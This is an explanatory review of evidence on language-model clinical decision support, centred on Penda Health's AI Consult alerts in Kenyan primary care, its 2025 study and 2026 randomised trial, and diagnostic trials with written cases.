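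Fourteen of the trainees used AI as a source of ideas, often for possible diagnoses. One said, "I let myself be inspired, but I don't let myself be persuaded." Nine used it to check an opinion they had already formed. Fourteen stressed that the decision remained theirs. Most had seen a model give false information, contradict itself or invent a reference, and they usually checked its answers against guidelines and other established sources.

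These habits are reassuring, but people are often unaware of what has influenced them. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had also learned to evaluate a model's output critically. Only three of the German trainees acknowledged that an answer had strongly influenced them or nearly done so. Others thought general practitioners were especially vulnerable because they often work without a colleague nearby. One trainee said that in hospital you just call the senior physician, but in a practice you are more inclined to ask AI.

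Trainees also recognised that they need knowledge to check an answer, and senior clinicians elsewhere share this concern. In *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 professionals worried about AI errors that sound confident. A consultant surgeon said that one can usually detect a junior doctor's mistakes, for instance from uncertainty in their voice, but that a junior may not feel able to question an AI that sounds confident.

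Evidence from live care is more encouraging, though limited. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's assessment with those of physicians who didn't. A classifier could hardly distinguish the two sets, and the researchers found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would also be similar if the physicians ignored the chatbot, or if its assessments usually matched their own. The comparison can't show how they would have responded to a wrong assessment.

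Asking for the doctor's opinion before showing the model's advice can encourage independent judgement. Liu and colleagues describe a supervision method called DEFT-AI that requires trainees to give their opinion first, and several of the German trainees already do this on their own. If the hospital records the doctor's first opinion, the model's advice and the final decision, reviewers can see when the advice corrected a mistake and when it caused one.

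Recording an opinion before seeing the model's suggestion takes time, so a hospital might reserve it for decisions where an error would be serious. It also works only if the doctor knows enough to form an opinion. A doctor treating the 82-year-old can decide how soon to restart apixaban without the model, but a doctor asking about an unfamiliar disease may have no opinion to record. Calling a specialist may then be a better check than rereading the model's suggestion.

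## Error rates and patient outcomes in trials and live care

Most experiments on how clinicians respond to advice use written cases, so they can't show whether the advice helps patients. The largest tests of a language model with real patients come from Penda Health, a network of primary care clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, provide most of the care there, and a tool called AI Consult checks their work during the visit. In a randomised trial published in 2026, AI Consult improved officers' recorded decisions but had no clear effect on patient outcomes.

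### How AI Consult's alerts work

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) describe the version that Penda introduced in January 2025 in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. The previous version gave feedback only when a clinician clicked a button, and clinicians used it in about 60% of visits. The new version automatically sends the record so far to GPT-4o whenever an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medications. The prompt also contains a summary of the relevant guidelines, information about Penda's clinics and sample answers. The model returns a colour, a reason for it and an action to consider.

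| Colour | Meaning | What the officer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Green | No concerns | A tick |
| Yellow | Moderate concern | A bell, which the officer can open or ignore |
| Red | Safety-critical problem | A pop-up that the officer must acknowledge before continuing |

An officer can acknowledge a red alert without changing anything. If the officer changes the record, for example by removing an unnecessary antibiotic, the model checks it again and may return a different colour. Penda added the green tick because officers who saw nothing on the screen waited in case an alert was coming.

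Penda used definitions and examples in the prompt, not a numerical threshold, to separate the alert colours. Early versions gave too many red alerts about missing details in the patient's history, so Penda made the prompt more lenient. It also added examples to make the model give a red alert when vital signs were missing. Ordinary code could detect a missing temperature every time, but AI Consult relies on the model to do it.

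### Fewer errors in the 2025 study

Between 30 January and 18 April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of the officers at each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the tool ran silently and recorded the alerts it would have shown. The paper reports 39,849 visits, although the two groups add up to 39,579. Physicians who didn't know which officers had the tool rated the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as an error.

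The table covers the main study period, which began on 1 March. Its error rates are calculated from the published relative reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error.

| Type of error | Without AI Consult | With AI Consult | Relative reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% |

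The tool prevented a treatment error in about one visit in 14, but about half of the visits still contained one.

Giving officers the tool was not enough to produce these results. In the first month, diagnostic errors were 6.4% lower with the tool and treatment errors 4.3% lower, but neither difference was statistically significant. At the start, 35% to 40% of visits in both groups ended with a red alert unresolved, including alerts that were hidden from officers without the tool. Penda then made the software faster, coached officers and showed them how their rates of unresolved alerts compared with their colleagues'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among the others.

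Officers also seem to have learned from the alerts. The share of visits in which the model rated at least one part of the record red on first check fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool and barely changed in the other group.

The final colour of the treatment check gave some indication of how likely a treatment error was. Physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended red, 54% of those that ended yellow and even 34% of those that ended green. For the choice of tests, the colours gave no indication of which visits had errors.

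These ratings have weaknesses. When two physicians rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained an error was only 0.22 to 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They also judged the written record, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes, which may have made some of their visits look better. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

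Penda also phoned patients eight days after the visit. Of those treated by officers with the tool, 3.8% were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others. This difference was not statistically significant, and about 60% of patients did not respond. Officers with the tool spent a median of 16.4 minutes on each visit, compared with 13.0 minutes for those without it.

Korom and colleagues found no case where AI Consult's advice caused harm. But one infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen died after the tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and reassessing the child's breathing. This happened early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear, and nobody knows whether the clinician saw them.

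### The randomised trial

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI Consult improves patients' health. Between April and July 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without the tool. They enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed data from 9,347. The tool used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, which is much less capable than the models of late 2026.

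The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included returning with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14. Family physicians who didn't know which group a patient was in then decided whether each reported event counted as treatment failure.

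| | With AI Consult | Without AI Consult |
|---|---|---|
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failure | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Hospitalised or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |

After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08. The odds are the number of patients whose treatment failed divided by the number whose treatment did not, and a ratio below 1 favours the tool. The interval includes 1, so the result is compatible with no effect. In absolute terms, the result is compatible with a range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

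The recorded decisions did improve. The physicians reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds of a higher rating for a diagnosis or treatment plan were about 1.7 times as high with the tool. Running the model cost about 4 US cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. The trial raised no safety concern, but it was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Why the raw and adjusted results differ

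The raw figures slightly favour the officers without the tool:

- raw odds ratio = (102/4,591) / (94/4,560) ≈ 1.08

The adjusted ratio of 0.77 favours the tool. The reversal most likely occurred because the researchers randomised officers rather than patients, and some clinics ended up with many more patients in one group. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at Zimmerman whoever provides it, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

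An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, with sicker patients | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 90 of 3,000 (3.0%) |
| Clinic B | 36 of 3,000 (1.2%) | 9 of 1,000 (0.9%) |
| Both clinics | 76 of 4,000 (1.9%) | 99 of 4,000 (2.5%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall, because most of its patients come from the clinic where failure is common. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

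The adjusted figure from the main analysis, which accounts for clinic and officer, is the better guide to the tool's effect, but it doesn't show that the tool works. When the researchers also adjusted for factors such as age, sex and diagnosis, the ratio was 0.72, with an interval from 0.50 to 1.03. The estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

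### What officers did after 1,000 red alerts

The panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 cases in which AI Consult had given a red alert.

| Question | Panel's answers |
|---|---|
| Was the advice safe and appropriate? | Definitely 49.4%, mostly 42.4%, neutral 4.0%, somewhat unsafe or inappropriate 3.1%, unsafe and inappropriate 1.1% |
| Did the officer follow it? | Fully 19.5%, partly 57.3%, not at all 23.2% |
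| Was the officer's response justified? | Yes 28.4%, no 71.6% |

About 92% of the advice was sound and 4% was not, yet the panel thought most officers responded badly to it. If the panel approved of all 195 officers who followed the advice fully, it approved of only 89 of the other 805 responses. In experiments on automation bias, clinicians have followed wrong advice, but relying too little on the advice was the more common problem here.

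Some of the officers may have had good reasons they didn't write down, such as a patient who couldn't afford a test. Others may have stopped trusting the alerts. In the 2025 survey, one clinician complained that the tool "keeps on changing the approach of management". Another had received red alerts for prescribing injections, even after recording that the patient was vomiting everything and couldn't keep medicine down.

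The review covers only problems the model flagged, so it can't show how many dangerous decisions received a green tick. Accepting every red alert automatically would not be safe, because about one in 24 contained unsafe or inappropriate advice.

### Why better decisions may not show in outcomes

Many patients in primary care recover whatever the clinician does. About 60% of patients in the trial had a fever or an infection, and a child with a cold will usually get better with or without an antibiotic. Alastair Denniston, one of the researchers, says in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that even meaningful improvements in clinical reasoning may change outcomes only slightly when many illnesses resolve without much treatment.

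Combining the two Penda studies gives a rough estimate of how few treatment failures the tool might prevent. Without the tool, about 570 of every 1,000 visits in the 2025 study contained a treatment error. In the trial, only about 20 of every 1,000 patients had a treatment failure. Even if every failure resulted from an error, only about one error in 28 would have led to a failure. The tool prevented about 72 treatment errors per 1,000 visits, so if these were typical errors, it would prevent at most two or three failures. It could prevent more if it stopped the most serious errors, as the red alerts are meant to do.

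The researchers had planned the trial to detect a much larger effect, a fall from 20 failures per 1,000 patients to 10. A standard formula gives the approximate number of patients needed in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂:

- *n* = 1.5 × 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor of 1.5 is the trial's own allowance for the similarity between patients who see the same officer.

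| Failures per 1,000 without the tool | Failures per 1,000 with it | Patients needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | About 7,000 |
| 20 | 15 | About 32,000 |
| 20 | 17.5 | About 140,000 |

The trial was therefore large enough to show that a halving of treatment failure is unlikely, but much too small to detect the two or three prevented failures that the 2025 results suggest. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in hospitalisations and deaths could take more than 100,000 patients. They decided not to extend the trial.

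Fourteen days is also too short for some benefits to appear. Among patients newly diagnosed with high blood pressure, only 17% in the tool group and 24% in the other group started treatment. Untreated high blood pressure may cause a stroke years later, but it seldom makes patients return to a clinic within two weeks.

Officers fully followed only one red alert in five, which reduces the effect further. The groups may also have been too similar. The trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some officers in the control group had probably already used AI Consult and may have remembered what they learned from it.

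Patients' reactions can also be a misleading measure of care. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who received medication the physicians judged inappropriate sought care outside Penda, compared with 12.3% of those who received only appropriate medication. Some patients may have wanted an antibiotic and gone elsewhere to get one. If so, a tool that discourages unnecessary prescriptions could appear to make care worse.

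Another possibility is that decisions improved less than the ratings suggest. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the records that the physicians rated. Measures that depended less on the quality of the notes showed no clear improvement. For example, officers prescribed antibiotics to 76% of feverish patients with the tool and 79% without it. These groups were small, so a modest improvement could have gone undetected, but the contrast between the ratings and these measures is a good reason to count prescriptions and tests as well as rate notes.

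### Trials with written cases

Researchers who use written cases can score every answer, so they don't have to wait for rare events. The best-known early trials tested GPT-4, which is now several generations old.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 US physicians had an hour to work through up to six cases. They earned points for plausible diagnoses, for evidence for and against each one, and for sensible next steps. Physicians with GPT-4 scored two points higher than those without it (95% confidence interval, 4 points lower to 8 points higher). As Sánchez notes, this interval excludes a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone scored much higher, but the researchers had refined its prompt in advance, while the physicians wrote their own.

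Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested decisions with no single right answer, which are closer to grey-zone cases. One case involved a patient with a 2 cm lung lump found by chance. An immediate biopsy might suit a patient who is unlikely to return, while repeat scans might suit one with a short life expectancy. For each case, a panel of five experts agreed on a list of reasonable answers and assigned points to each.

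The 92 physicians in this trial scored higher with GPT-4, averaging 43.0% with it and 35.7% without it, an adjusted difference of 6.5 points. They also took about two minutes longer per case. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, about the same as the physicians who used it. The scoring lists included more good answers than anyone was likely to give, so a low percentage does not necessarily mean poor performance.

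The scoring probably favoured GPT-4. Wrong answers lost no points, so a physician could raise their score by copying a long list of suggestions, even if some were bad. In practice, a bad suggestion such as an unnecessary biopsy can injure the patient. The result is encouraging evidence that a model can remind physicians of options and considerations they would have missed, but it doesn't show that they chose better between those options. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* lists scoring as one of several possible reasons the two trials differed.

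Pooled studies suggest that language models slightly improve physicians' diagnoses on average. *The Effect of LLM Assistance on Diagnostic Accuracy* (Tretow, Schwebel and colleagues, 2025) combined 15 studies with 498 physicians and found an effect size, Hedges' *g*, of 0.20. Hedges' *g* is the difference between the average scores with and without the model, divided by the spread of the scores and slightly corrected for small samples. *AI helps doctors make slightly better diagnoses* (Yesil Science, 2026) reports that an update covering 42 studies up to June 2026 found a *g* of 0.22, with a confidence interval from 0.18 to 0.27.

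If scores follow a bell curve, a *g* of 0.22 means the average physician with a model does better than about 59% of physicians without one. If models gave no benefit, the figure would be 50%. The effect varied widely between specialties and models, and most of the studies used simulated settings or were preprints. The average also includes many older models, so current ones may help more than it suggests.

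One study with a newer model reports a much larger gain. In *Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases*, 42 orthopaedic physicians diagnosed 40 cases, then diagnosed them again after reading suggestions from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Accuracy rose from 42% to 69% among mid-career physicians and from 59% to 83% among senior ones. No group repeated the cases without the model, so some of the gain may have come from seeing each case twice.

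### A trial of certified software

Regulatory approval doesn't guarantee that software will make physicians more accurate. Prof. Valmed, a language-model system, received the European Union's CE mark in March 2025, which allows its sale for medical use. MedPage Today's *AI Diagnosing Rheumatic Disease?* (2026) describes ALLIANCE, a randomised trial of the software with 82 physicians in Germany and Norway. Each physician diagnosed three published cases of rheumatic disease, first without help and then with either Prof. Valmed or their usual resources. The table also draws on Yesil Science's *AI did not improve doctors' diagnostic accuracy* (2026).

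| | Prof. Valmed | Usual resources |
|---|---|---|
| First-choice diagnosis correct, before help | 22.2% | 23.3% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct, after help | 33.3% | 35.0% |
| Correct diagnosis among the top three, after help | 49.2% | 39.2% |
| Average time per case | 94 seconds | 206 seconds |

Prof. Valmed more than halved the time per case, but neither difference in accuracy after help was statistically significant. With the software, the physicians' average confidence rose from 39% to 57% and their accuracy rose from 22% to 33%, so their overconfidence grew from 17 to 24 percentage points. Confidence also exceeded accuracy in the other group.

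When the software worked alone, its first diagnosis was right 33.3% of the time. There were only three cases, so it may have consistently solved one and missed two, and the result may reflect those cases more than rheumatology in general. About three quarters of the physicians were not rheumatologists, and specialists might use the software differently. Saving time is still a benefit, as long as physicians don't become more confident in wrong answers.

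### Rules, models and hybrids have not met in a trial

In all these trials, the comparison group had usual care or conventional resources. No published trial appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to rules alone, a model alone or a hybrid of the two, and compared errors or patient outcomes. Lu and colleagues compared rules and models using past records and benchmark questions, not with clinicians treating patients.

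Penda has tried both approaches, but at different times. In 2019 and 2020, it added decision trees to its record software to remind officers what the guidelines recommend for some common conditions. Korom and colleagues report that adherence to guidelines rose from the national baseline of 40% to over 90% within 12 months. This rise is not comparable with AI Consult's 13% reduction in treatment errors, which was measured across almost every kind of visit, including many that no rule addressed. Adherence was measured only for the conditions the rules covered, without a control group and during other efforts to improve care.

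A fair trial would give three groups of officers the same screen with red, yellow and green alerts, and vary only the source of the alerts. Researchers could count errors separately for conditions with clear rules and for grey-zone cases, since the best system may differ between them. Errors are common enough to make such a trial practical, but patient outcomes would be much harder to compare. By the formula above, detecting a fall from 20 treatment failures per 1,000 patients to 15 takes about 16,000 patients per group, or 48,000 for three groups. The difference between two useful systems would probably be even smaller.
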